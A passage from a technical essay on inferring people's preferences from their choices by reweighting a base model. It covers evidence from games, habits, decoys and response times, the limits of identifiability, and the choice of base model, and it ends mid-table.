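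Jacob and colleagues also scored the whole distribution by the log-probability it gave to the move each person played. For the strongest chess players, the average loss fell from 1.440 nats per move with imitation alone to 1.418 with the best tilt. That gain of 0.022 nats is far smaller than the 0.35 nats by which the story writer departs from the base model. The players surely care about winning more than such a small gain would imply, but the imitation model learned from people who were trying to win, so it already reflects most of what the players want.

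The tilt helped more in slower games. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points of accuracy when each side had three minutes, and 2.2 points (with a standard error of about 0.6) when each had fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. The costly-attention account predicts this, since people with more time can find out more about their options. But players choose their own time limits, and those who choose slow games may differ in other ways.

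The chess and Go search doesn't follow the reweighting formula exactly. It penalises the KL divergence of q from P, where the formula comes from penalising the divergence of P from q. Setting the derivative to zero gives

P(x) = λ q(x) / (a − v(x))

where v(x) is the value of the move, λ is the strength of the penalty, and a is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each base probability still gets a multiplier that grows with value, but bad moves lose less. Take a move whose probability the tilt leaves unchanged, and another that is worse by 3λ. The worse move keeps a quarter of its base probability here, and would keep only a twentieth under the exponential formula. For small differences in value the two nearly agree. The results therefore support tilting a base model by value, but they don't single out the exponential.

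Jacob and colleagues applied the exact formula to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints to reach a team score of up to 25. The base model learned from about 236,000 two-player games, and a move's value was the expected final score if everyone followed the base model afterwards. Here b is 1/λ, so raising a move's value by λ points multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

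| λ, in points | Human moves predicted | Average team score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (search alone) | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | about the same as imitation | 15.2 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

At λ = 10, the tilt did not reliably change how well the model predicted single moves, but it greatly improved predictions of how games turn out. People in the training games averaged 15.9 points, compared with 15.2 for the tilted model and 8.8 for imitation alone. Sampling moves from an imitation model produces occasional blunders that lose the whole game. These blunders are too rare to affect move-by-move accuracy much, and the tilt removes most of them because their expected score is so low.

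The third test was a no-talking version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. With game scores running from 0 to 1 and λ set to 0.1, the tilted model predicted people's orders about as well as imitation alone and scored about 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation model. With λ = 0.001, it predicted less well than imitation but about 6% better than search with no penalty. Two earlier agents that relied on self-play matched only 29% and 38% of human orders. Unlike in chess and Go, no strength of tilt clearly predicted better than imitation.

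Using a single λ also assumes that everyone is equally precise. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead draws λ from a probability distribution, which can be read as a population of players who differ in how closely they follow custom. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the paper's agent had the highest average scores among all participants who played more than two games. These scores measure how well the agent plays with humans, so they are only indirect evidence that it predicts them well.

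Pooling choices from people who differ in precision can distort the inferred desirabilities. Suppose two writers share the story writer's desirabilities, but one has b = 0 and the other b = 2. Their combined shares are 34% description, 22% dialogue and 44% plot turns. Fitting the formula with b = 1 puts a plot turn 2.06 above description, close to the correct 2.08, but puts dialogue only 0.28 above description instead of 0.69. No single value of b reproduces both gaps.

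### Habits

The base model comes from many people in games, but from the person's own habits in policy compression, a theory developed by the psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy that treats every situation differently takes more memory than one that mostly repeats the same action, and the theory assumes that this memory is limited. The best policy within the limit makes an action's probability proportional to its overall frequency times exp(b × reward). Habit therefore contributes a log-probability that is added to b × reward, as it does under rational inattention.

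The theory predicts that people's mistakes will favor the actions they take most often. Suppose someone presses key A on half of all trials and keys B and C on a quarter each. On trials where only B earns a reward, the theory predicts twice as many mistaken presses of A as of C, whereas plain softmax on the rewards predicts equal numbers. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024), Lai and Gershman reported a bias of this kind towards frequent actions. It grew when people had more situations to remember and when they had less time to respond. Because the experimenters set the rewards, the extra choices of frequent actions probably don't reflect a liking for those actions, although a simple count of choices would suggest one.

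Other habits are personal and persist even when they serve no purpose. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A to work four days running, although route B is shorter. The usual soft-rational model, Boltzmann rationality, treats each day's choice as independent given the goal, so it still predicts B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead reweight whole policies, multiplying each policy's base weight by the exponential of b times its expected reward. After each observed action, they update the policies' probabilities by Bayes' rule.

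Suppose 20% of commuters habitually take route A, 70% take B and 10% take C. Each commuter follows their habit nine days in ten and otherwise picks one of the other two routes at random. Before we observe any of a commuter's trips, the chance that they take A is 22%. After we see them take A once, the chance that they take it next time is 75%, and after four trips, all by A, it is 90%.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They predicted a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people in the same kitchens, although it used no human data beyond the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

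They supplied the reward rather than inferring it. Their results still matter for inference, because a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known will probably infer the wrong reward when it isn't. The two models also imply different amounts of evidence in the same record. The commuter's four trips are four pieces of evidence that A is desirable if each was a separate decision, but closer to one piece if they all came from one habit. Similarly, a writer who opens every scene with description may have decided to do so only once, years ago.

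The reweighting model can account for such a habit if the base model learns from this particular writer. But the writer's steady tastes then become part of the base model too, as with rational inattention.

### One person, few choices

Learning an individual's tastes is harder than predicting players who share a goal, because the person may make only a dozen or so choices. Two studies fitted feature weights to records this short. Neither used a base model, so they test whether a weighted sum of features can represent how desirable one person finds each option, but not the rest of the reweighting formula.

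*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports a test with 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices between two answers to a prompt. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights on the shared scoring functions. In the other 15, one answer was the default from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version tailored to the volunteer. The volunteers chose the tailored answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some of that preference may reflect changes that most people would like. Showing each volunteer answers tailored to somebody else would help measure how much.

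The evidence on fewer choices comes from language models simulating users. Tailored answers beat the default 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Fifteen questions, each chosen to be as informative as possible, were as useful as more than 40 random ones. But each simulated user had just two traits, such as a liking for concise answers, and real tastes are unlikely to be so simple.

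*From Weights to Words* begins with a language model's description of each option as 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a weight for each from 20 choices. To reduce them, a language model wrote reasons for choosing between pairs of options and condensed these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. In the experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 each made 20 choices between films.

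For participants who gave no feedback beyond their choices, weights on the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This advantage may not come from the dimensions being named, since ten dimensions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the options vary most, did about as well as the named ones on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas.

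Even ten weights are a lot to estimate from 20 choices. The d/(2n) approximation gives an expected error of 0.25 nats per choice, and guessing by coin toss loses only 0.69. This is why it helps to ask people about the model's inferences. Letting participants affirm or remove each inference raised accuracy by another 4.5 points on dilemmas, but the change on films was indistinguishable from zero (−0.7 points). Letting them adjust each inference on a five-level scale added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. The gains were largest after the first few choices and shrank as participants made more choices.

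The film participants who affirmed or removed inferences clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, though it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because they had helped to write it, or the feedback may have captured something real about their tastes that 20 choices between films don't reveal. Prediction accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

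### Paraphrases and decoys

Plain softmax gives paraphrases too much total probability, as it does with the red and blue buses. Suppose a tool offers the story writer two wordings of the same plot turn, alongside description and dialogue. The writer doesn't care which wording is used, so plot turns should still make up 40% of the choices, 20% for each wording.

With scores fitted to the original three options, plain softmax predicts that the two plot turns will together take 0.8/1.4 of the choices, or 57%. If we instead fit the scores to the new record, each plot turn scores 0.41 below description, whereas the single plot turn scored 0.29 above it. Adding a reworded version of the plot turn has therefore reversed the writer's apparent preference between plot turn and description.

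If the base model splits the plot turn's probability of 0.1 equally between the wordings, the reweighting model still puts each wording 2.08 above description.

The model has to split probability between paraphrases the way the writer would choose between them by default. A language model might give one wording 0.08 and the other 0.02 because the second contains an unusual word. If the writer sees both and picks at random, the log-ratio of choice share to model probability is 1.39 higher for the rarer wording, which falsely implies that the writer prefers it. Adding up the shares and the probabilities of all the paraphrases before taking the log-ratio avoids this, but someone first has to decide which texts count as paraphrases.

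A base model doesn't help with decoys, which are options that almost nobody should want but that make a similar, better option more popular. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. When people choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee, 70% choose Paris and 30% choose London. The organiser then adds a trip to London without the coffee, and 40% now choose London with coffee. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have observed versions of it in people, jays and honeybees.

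Under plain softmax, as under any random-utility model, adding an option can't raise an existing option's share, so London with coffee can't rise above 30%. De Peuter and colleagues describe the effect as a violation of independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the preference between two others. The reweighting model also satisfies this principle as long as the new option doesn't change the others' relative base probabilities or desirabilities. One could let the base probabilities depend on the menu, and rational inattention allows something like this, but the formula doesn't predict which way they would move.

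De Peuter and colleagues use a psychological model in which preferences are stable but perception is noisy. A person has only a rough impression of how good each trip is, but can also compare the trips feature by feature, more reliably in some cases than others. London with coffee is at least as good as London without it in every respect, and this counts in its favour. The comparison with Paris is less clear. Someone who combines both kinds of evidence sensibly will sometimes switch to London.

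This model is too slow to compute for routine use, so the tests used neural networks trained to approximate it. Its total log-loss on held-out choices was between about 1% and 6% lower than Bradley–Terry's on all four sets of human choices tested, which were about hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. A simpler rival, the linear context logit, adjusts the weight of each feature according to the average features of the options on offer. It predicted better than the basic model on districts and cars, and worse on hotels and properties.

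An autocomplete tool that lists several suggestions might make a good plot turn more attractive by placing a clumsy version of it underneath as a decoy. Decoys have little opportunity to affect choices when the tool shows one suggestion at a time.

### Predicting choices and recovering preferences

De Peuter and colleagues also used the voting-district data to check the inferred preferences themselves. The original researchers had asked people which of two districts was more compact, and had separately asked small groups to rank larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the paired choices and compared the ranking it implied with the rankings people gave. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

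| Model | Log-loss on held-out choices (lower is better) | Agreement with rankings (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Noisy-perception model | 3,371 | 0.62 |

The linear context logit was the better predictor, but the noisy-perception model came much closer to the rankings. The noisy-perception model put 81% of district pairs in the same order as the people did, compared with 64% for the linear context logit and 58% for Bradley–Terry. A flexible model can learn patterns in how people respond to a menu and still attribute them to the wrong cause.

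The two columns come from slightly different fits. For the rankings, De Peuter and colleagues added penalties that kept the parameters for context effects and noise close to plausible values. They report that without these penalties, the fits agreed poorly with the rankings. Recovering preferences therefore depended partly on assumptions that did not come from the choices. The rankings are also people's judgements of compactness, and ranking has its own difficulties, so they are only indirect evidence of what the choosers thought.

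When the chooser is a language model, experimenters can set its preferences themselves. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines based on noise, price and three other attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five random attribute weights, some positive and some negative, and trained the model on choices that followed them. They did not include the weights in the training data.

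They then fitted a logistic regression to 16 of the model's decisions per character, using the differences between the two options' attributes. The fitted weights had an average correlation with the target weights of 0.82 early in training and 0.92 later. The correlation may fall short of 1 partly because the model didn't fully learn the preferences and partly because the regression didn't fully recover them, and this test can't separate the two causes. The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, so the test covers their relative sizes but not the precision b.

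This test was easier than inferring preferences from a log of what a person accepted. The regression used the same five attributes that determined the choices, in the same additive form, and there was no base-model term to misspecify. It also used the model's probability for each option, so it treated a choice made with 98% probability very differently from one made with 52%. Those two choices would look identical in a record of a person's choices.

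Atkinson and colleagues also asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. At the earlier stage, when its choices already followed the targets closely, the correlation between its reports and the weights fitted to its choices was only 0.25. By the later stage it was 0.83, although the training had never rewarded accurate reports. In smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the choices matched the targets about as well, but the correlation ended up negative, so relying on those models' reports to infer their preferences would have been worse than guessing.

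## What choices determine and what they leave open

A longer record reduces the uncertainty in fitted desirabilities, but even an endless record and an exactly correct reweighting model would leave some questions about a person's wants unanswered. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. Unlimited data on the story writer would determine the shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the middle of a chapter, and the corresponding shares in every other situation, but many combinations of base model, precision and desirabilities produce those same shares.

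### Level, unit and base

Adding the same constant to the desirability of every option in a situation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as in the first example, and the constant can differ between situations. Suppose the writer's choices imply that a plot turn is 2.08 more desirable than description in the middle of a chapter and 1.00 more desirable at the end. If b is the same throughout, the writer cares more about the choice between the two in the middle than at the end. But the writer might still much prefer a plot turn at the end to one in the middle, because every option at the end could be ten points more desirable. If a company ranked its users' documents by fitted desirability to find out which they most enjoyed writing, the order would depend on the constants it had picked.

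Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many unknowns the choices leave open. With n situations and k options in each, there are n × k desirabilities to find. The shares in each situation add up to one, so they supply only k − 1 independent numbers, or n × (k − 1) in all. That leaves n unknowns, one for each situation.

Choices also don't determine the unit of desirability, because b and u appear only as a product. The usual convention is to set the unit to one, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) does. The ratio of one lead to another doesn't depend on the unit. Whatever b is, a plot turn's lead over description is three times dialogue's lead over description, since ln 8 is three times ln 2.

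Because the unit is free, we can't tell from two people's choices which of them wants something more. If a second writer's choices put plot turns only 1.04 above description, that writer may want plot turns half as much as the first, or may want them just as much and choose half as precisely.

The split between the base model and desirability matters most for this method, but choices don't determine it. If we multiply each base probability by exp(h(x)), for any function h(x), then rescale and subtract h(x)/b from each desirability, the two changes cancel and the predictions stay the same. All five base models in this table reproduce the writer's shares exactly, with b = 1.

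| Base probabilities | Description | Dialogue | Plot turn | Plot turn minus description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| A third each | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.63 |

Moving a tenth of the base probability from description to plot turns cuts the plot turn's lead by about two fifths. The third row is plain softmax. In the fourth row, the writer is following a habit and has no particular desires, and in the last row, the writer prefers description.

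Robotics researchers also have to choose a base model. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) states that demonstrations alone can't separate an unknown reference policy (its term for the base model) from the reward. When the researchers replaced a uniform reference policy with one that depended on the robot's situation, the method performed better on some simulated movement tasks and worse on others.

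### Wanting a thing or wanting what it leads to

When choices lead to other choices, a further ambiguity appears. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the simple example of somebody moving from place A to place B, who may like B or may dislike A.

In the earlier two-word text, the first word is A or B, a good ending usually follows A, and the writer begins with A 74% of the time. The table gives two sets of desirabilities that produce identical behaviour at every step.

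| Choice | Wants good endings | Likes each step for itself |
|---|---|---|
| First word A | 0 | 0.39 |
| First word B | 0 | −0.65 |
| Good ending after A | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| Other ending after A | 0 | −1.31 |
| Good ending after B | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Other ending after B | 0 | −0.26 |

For each text, the two steps add up to 0.92 less in the second column than in the first. Because this difference is the same for all four texts, it doesn't affect which texts the writer produces. The two writers would differ only if the circumstances changed. For example, if asked for a one-word text, the first would use A half the time, while the second would still use it 74% of the time.

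Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of change reward shaping. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, the shaped reward is

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ attaches any number we like to each situation, s′ is the situation that comes next, E is the average over what that might be, and γ is the discount factor, which measures how much the next step counts compared with this one. It works like a loan. Entering a situation costs γΦ(s′), and being there pays Φ(s′) one step later, which is worth the same amount at the time of the choice. Everything cancels except Φ for the starting situation, which no choice can affect.

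As Kang recounts, the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind when the consequences and the discount factor are known. Cao and colleagues express the same result by saying that an analyst can assign any value to being in each situation, counting everything that may follow, and exactly one reward function will then fit the observed behaviour.

The simplest decision is to make every situation worth zero. The reward that fits is then the logarithm of the observed choice probability, as van der Laan and colleagues point out. Exponentiating the rewards in any situation gives back the choice probabilities, which add up to one. The value of the situation is the logarithm of that sum, which is zero, so the person has nothing to gain by planning ahead. Softmax then returns exactly the observed probabilities. The second column of the table uses the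 same construction with a base model, and each entry is ln(P/q) for that step.

Log-probabilities used as rewards therefore fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, including a habit, a misunderstanding or the output of a random number generator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point and adds that a convention can pick one of the rewards that fit, but this reward need not be the person's own.

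Some useful quantities are the same for every reward that fits. Suppose the writer now only picks an opening, A or B, and the tool writes the ending. The base model gives the openings equal probability. The tool produces a good ending 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Let d be how much more the writer likes opening A than opening B, apart from the ending, and w how much the writer wants a good ending. The total advantage of A is d + 0.8w. If the writer picks A 83% of the time, the log-odds are 1.6, so every reward that fits has d + 0.8w = 1.6. The writer could care only about endings (d = 0, w = 2), only about openings (d = 1.6, w = 0), or about both, in any mixture on the line between them.

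Under all of these readings, always picking A is worth 1.6 more to the writer than always picking B. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in value between any two ways of behaving is the same for every reward that fits the choices, so the log-probabilities can be used in place of the unknown reward. The log-probabilities can also replace the reward when predicting what the person would do if an option were removed.

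These results hold only while the actions' consequences and the discount factor stay the same. If an update changed the tool's success rates to 60% after A and 40% after B, A's advantage would become d + 0.2w. The writer who cares about endings would then pick A 60% of the time, while the one who cares about openings would still pick it 83% of the time. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that patterns in people's decisions shift when the rules they face change. Predicting behaviour after such a change requires the actual reward, because other rewards that fit the earlier choices can predict different behaviour.

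### When the answer is unique

Ortega finds a similar limit for choices that follow Bayes' rule. Choices within a context depend only on how the options differ in the sum of their reward and the value of what follows. An analyst can add any amount to all the rewards in a context without changing the choices made there, provided the value of the context rises by the same amount. The choices therefore determine relative incentives within a context, but not their absolute level or a unique division into reward and later value.

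Dvijotham and Todorov, by contrast, state that in their framework a person's behaviour uniquely determines the cost and value functions. This is consistent with the other results because they take as known much of what those results leave free. They assume that the analyst knows the passive dynamics, which fixes the base model, and that the cost of departing from those dynamics is exactly the KL divergence, which fixes the unit of cost. They also attach costs to states alone, so a state costs the same however the person reached it. They acknowledge that without this structure, a continuum of cost functions is compatible with the same behaviour.

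The assumption about states rules out the second column of the table above, where a good ending is worth 0.08 after A and 1.12 after B. If good endings have to be worth the same after both, A's lead over B disappears, as it did under the OptV algorithm.

The assumption constrains values only if different routes lead to the same state. In writing, if the state is the whole text so far, a good ending after A and a good ending after B are different states and need not have equal value. To give them equal value, the analyst must also assume that they are equivalent.

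Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn from data how to separate reward from later value. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and builds the shaping formula into the classifier's score. According to Kang, the method recovers the reward only under four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, each action's outcome is certain, the states are well enough connected and represented in the data, and training reaches the exact solution. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

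### Options the person never had

If the base model gives an option a probability of zero, the formula predicts that the writer will never choose it, however desirable it is. Its absence from the writer's choices is therefore no evidence of whether the writer likes or dislikes it. If the writer chooses it anyway, the log-ratio is infinite, which shows only that the base model was wrong. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion has almost the same effect in practice.

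A log of accepts and rejects also leaves open how desirable the person finds anything the tool never shows. A model that fits feature weights to a writer's responses to prose can still calculate a desirability for a sonnet from its length and subject, but the result depends on the assumption that the writer cares about nothing else in a sonnet.

Options that are only sometimes missing can do more damage, because they distort the estimates for everything else. Suppose a length limit in the tool blocks plot turns in half of all situations, and nobody records when. The writer's shares for description, dialogue and plot turns are the usual 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 when plot turns are available, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when they are blocked. The overall shares are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An analyst who doesn't know about the limit will put a plot turn 1.10 above description instead of 2.08, mistaking the effect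 of the limit for a weaker preference for plot turns.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn of this problem in research on travel. A road network contains an enormous number of routes, and researchers can't see which of them a driver considered. With a flexible reward function, the effects of unavailable routes, recording errors and congestion can be mistaken for drivers' tastes. The function may then reproduce the observed trips well and still give wrong predictions about a new toll or a closed road.

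### The shape of the noise

The formula also assumes a particular pattern of randomness. In a direct choice between two finished continuations, the story writer would favour a plot turn over description by eight to one and dialogue over description by two to one. With the extreme-value noise behind softmax, the gap in desirability between a plot turn and description is three times the gap between dialogue and description. With normally distributed noise it is 2.8 times, so replacing one symmetric bell-shaped curve with another makes little difference here.

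Asymmetric noise in a person's choices can reverse the inferred preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, state that preferences cannot be inferred from choices that vary without some assumption about the noise. They define a preference as a higher average utility, but choices show only how often each option has the higher utility. Someone who narrowly favours description on six occasions in ten and strongly favours a plot turn on the other four will choose description more often, but may want plot turns more on average.

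They illustrate this with a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The utility of an amount is that amount to the power α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The person takes the gamble whenever α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that the person prefers the sure payment. But the gamble's utility is higher on average by about 0.05, because it can be much better than the sure payment when α is above 1.

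### A known reference point

An analyst can remove the free constants by fixing the desirability of one option, which economists call an anchor action, in every situation. For example, the analyst might reasonably assign zero reward to an outside option, such as buying nothing. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's proof that an anchor is enough to recover all the other rewards, including when choices are made in sequence, if the consequences of actions and the discount factor are known.

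Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor to an average over some reference way of behaving. For the story writer, we could require that the average desirability of the options, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is zero in every situation. Description would then have a desirability of −0.42, dialogue 0.28 and a plot turn 1.66.

In an autocomplete tool, dismissing the suggestion is a natural anchor because it is always available. If dismissing has a desirability of zero everywhere, we can compare suggestions between morning and evening, or between one story and another. But dismissing one may be more annoying in the middle of a sentence than during a pause. If its true desirability in mid-sentence is −1, every suggestion made there will appear one point more desirable than it is. We can't detect this error from the log, because a wrong anchor fits the choices as well as the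 right one.

A preference for simple explanations can also select a single answer. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that change over time and give an efficient algorithm for finding the reward with the fewest changes that still fits the behaviour exactly. In a second version, they look for rewards built from as few features as possible. In the two-word text, the same principle would favour the first column, where one liking for good endings replaces six separate tastes. That is sensible if people's tastes are usually simple, but the choices provide no evidence that they are.

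### More than one environment

Observing choices made with the same preferences under different conditions can separate wanting a thing from wanting what it leads to. Suppose that after the tool's update, the writer's use of opening A falls from 83% to 60%. The two rates give d + 0.8w = 1.6 and d + 0.2w = 0.4. Subtracting gives 0.6w = 1.2, so w = 2 and d = 0, which means the writer cares only about endings.

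Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ enough in the consequences of actions or in the discount factor. They also note that the inferred reward can be very sensitive to errors when the environments are too similar. In the example, an error in the change in log-odds is divided by 0.6. If the update had only reduced the difference in success rates from 0.8 to 0.75, the same error would be divided by 0.05, making its effect on the estimate twelve times as large.

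A deadline can serve the same purpose. A person has less future to consider as the deadline approaches, and almost none at the last choice, so changes in their behaviour give evidence of what they want for its own sake. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a single task with a fixed end is enough, provided the reward stays the same throughout and the analyst knows the value of the final outcome.

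All of this requires that preferences stay the same while conditions change. A writer may come to like opening A less because the updated tool writes it badly. With two unknowns and two environments, the equations have a solution whether or not the writer's tastes have changed, so testing the assumption requires a third environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead combines the behaviour of two or three experts who share a reward function but face different conditions, or who face the same conditions with different discount factors. Assuming a shared reward function may be reasonable for drivers who all want to arrive sooner, but it is much less reasonable for people writing stories.

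More environments also don't correct a base model that is wrong in the same way everywhere. If the true base probability of a plot turn relative to the other options is always twice what the model gives, every situation will add the same 0.69 (ln 2) to the estimated desirability of plot turns, and the estimates will agree perfectly with each other.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues model this by assuming that a larger momentary difference in utility always produces a quicker choice, without restricting the shape of the noise. They show that option x has at least as high an average utility as option y if, for every time limit, the person chooses x within that limit at least as often as y.

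Quick choices come from large differences. If x is never behind, then differences above any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average can't favour y. In the gambling example, the sure payment wins more often overall, but every difference larger than 0.83 favours the gamble. The fastest fifth of decisions are therefore all gambles, so the sure payment starts out behind and the test is inconclusive. The test doesn't reveal the preference for the gamble, but it prevents an analyst from wrongly inferring a preference for the sure payment. An analyst who trusts softmax loses nothing by applying the test, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from standard models always pass it in favour of the option the person prefers.

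If the noise is symmetric, response times also give information about pairs that the person has never compared. Suppose someone usually picks a plot turn over both description and dialogue. If rejecting description is easier than rejecting dialogue, the person should prefer dialogue to description, because description must be further behind the plot turn. If the person picks the plot turn with probability p, the correct measure of ease is the time within which they make the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of those picks, not their average time. If they pick the plot turn over description at odds of eight to one and over dialogue at four to one, the fractions are an eighth and a quarter.

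Researchers who train AI systems on human comparisons have also begun to use response times, mostly through the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the difference in reward equals the difference between the two choice probabilities, divided by twice the average response time. It proves that a model that learns from choices alone can't adapt to every new kind of user, and that adding response times removes this limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that learning the strength of preferences as well as their direction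 can help a model generalise.

Response times are especially useful when a dataset pools choices from anonymous people who disagree. Suppose one labeller favours answer x by 6 points and two others favour y by 2 points each. The average difference is 0.67 in favour of x, but x wins only 41% of the pooled comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model would rank y higher. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to estimate the average strength of preference without knowing who made which choice. Averaging strengths assumes that a point means the same for each person, which is the free-unit problem again.

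The main difficulty is that the signal is small. In the drift-diffusion model above, a choice between equally good options takes 0.25 units of time on average, and a choice in which one option is favored eight to one takes 0.19. Reading speed, suggestion length and interruptions can easily produce larger differences. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record the times. In an autocomplete log, even the time of a rejection is unclear, because a writer who keeps typing may have decided against the suggestion or may never have looked at it.

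We also can't use response times to work out how much of a choice comes from the base model and how much from desirability. If a writer picks description within half a second, the pull towards description was probably strong at that moment. In the random-utility version of the reweighting model, that pull is ln q(x) + b u(x) plus noise, and a fast choice could come from either of the first two terms. The writer may want description very much, or may have opened so many scenes with it that nothing else comes to mind as quickly.

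## Preferences already inside the base model

A language model learns from text written by people with preferences, so its predictions already reflect those preferences. The story writer's base model gives a plot turn a probability of 0.1 in the middle of a chapter, partly because most writers would rather write something else at that point. Dividing this writer's probability of choosing the turn by 0.1 removes the tastes this writer shares with them. Choices alone can't determine how much of that probability to attribute to the base model and how much to desirability, so the analyst has to decide what the base model should represent, and that decision fixes the meaning of u.

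### Four candidate bases

The table applies four possible bases to the story writer's usual shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with b = 1. The last row is a guess at what this writer would do with the same habits, skills and knowledge but no desires.

| Base | Description, dialogue, plot turn | Plot turn minus description | What u measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A third each | 0.29 | Everything that affects the choice, including habit and effort |
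| The average person | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.08 | How this writer differs from others |
| The writer's own past | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | How this writer has changed |
| The writer without desires | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.98 | Everything this writer wants |

We write n(x) for the desire-free probabilities and assume for now that they are the same for everyone. If the average person's tilt is v, the average-person base is q(x) ∝ n(x) exp(v(x)). If this writer's tilt is v + d, they choose x with probability P(x) ∝ n(x) exp(v(x) + d(x)). Both n and v cancel in the ratio P(x)/q(x), which is therefore proportional to exp(d(x)).

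In the table, v is 1.10 lower for a plot turn than for description, and d adds 2.08, for a total of 0.98 in favour of plot turns. So this writer prefers plot turns to description, but less than half as strongly as the average-person base suggests. If v had been 3 points lower for a plot turn than for description, the writer would have preferred description overall, but the average-person base would still have given 2.08 in favour of plot turns.

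If the base model is trained on the writer's own history, the fitted desirability, d, will be close to zero, because that history already reflects v + d. A language model can develop the same problem within a single document, since each prediction depends on the text so far. After three chapters full of plot turns, it may raise the probability of another from 0.1 to 0.3. The fitted d then shrinks, although the writer's taste hasn't changed. An analyst who wants to measure d therefore has to limit how much of the person's own text the model sees.

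### Three test cases

Suppose a reader choosing between a courteous reply and an insulting one picks the insult one time in a thousand, like almost everybody else. A vegetarian orders meat at one meal in twenty, while people in general order it at four in five. A writer uses the phrase "to be honest" in 4% of paragraphs, compared with 1% for other writers, but dislikes the phrase and deletes it when they notice it.

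The next table gives the desirability of each option relative to its alternative. The last column is for the case where, without desires, these people would pick the insult 10% of the time, order meat 60% of the time because most of the menu is meat, and leave the phrase in 8% of paragraphs.

| Option | Chance | Average person | Own past | Without desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting reply | −6.91 | 0 | 0 | −4.71 |
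| Meat dish | −2.94 | −4.33 | 0 | −3.35 |
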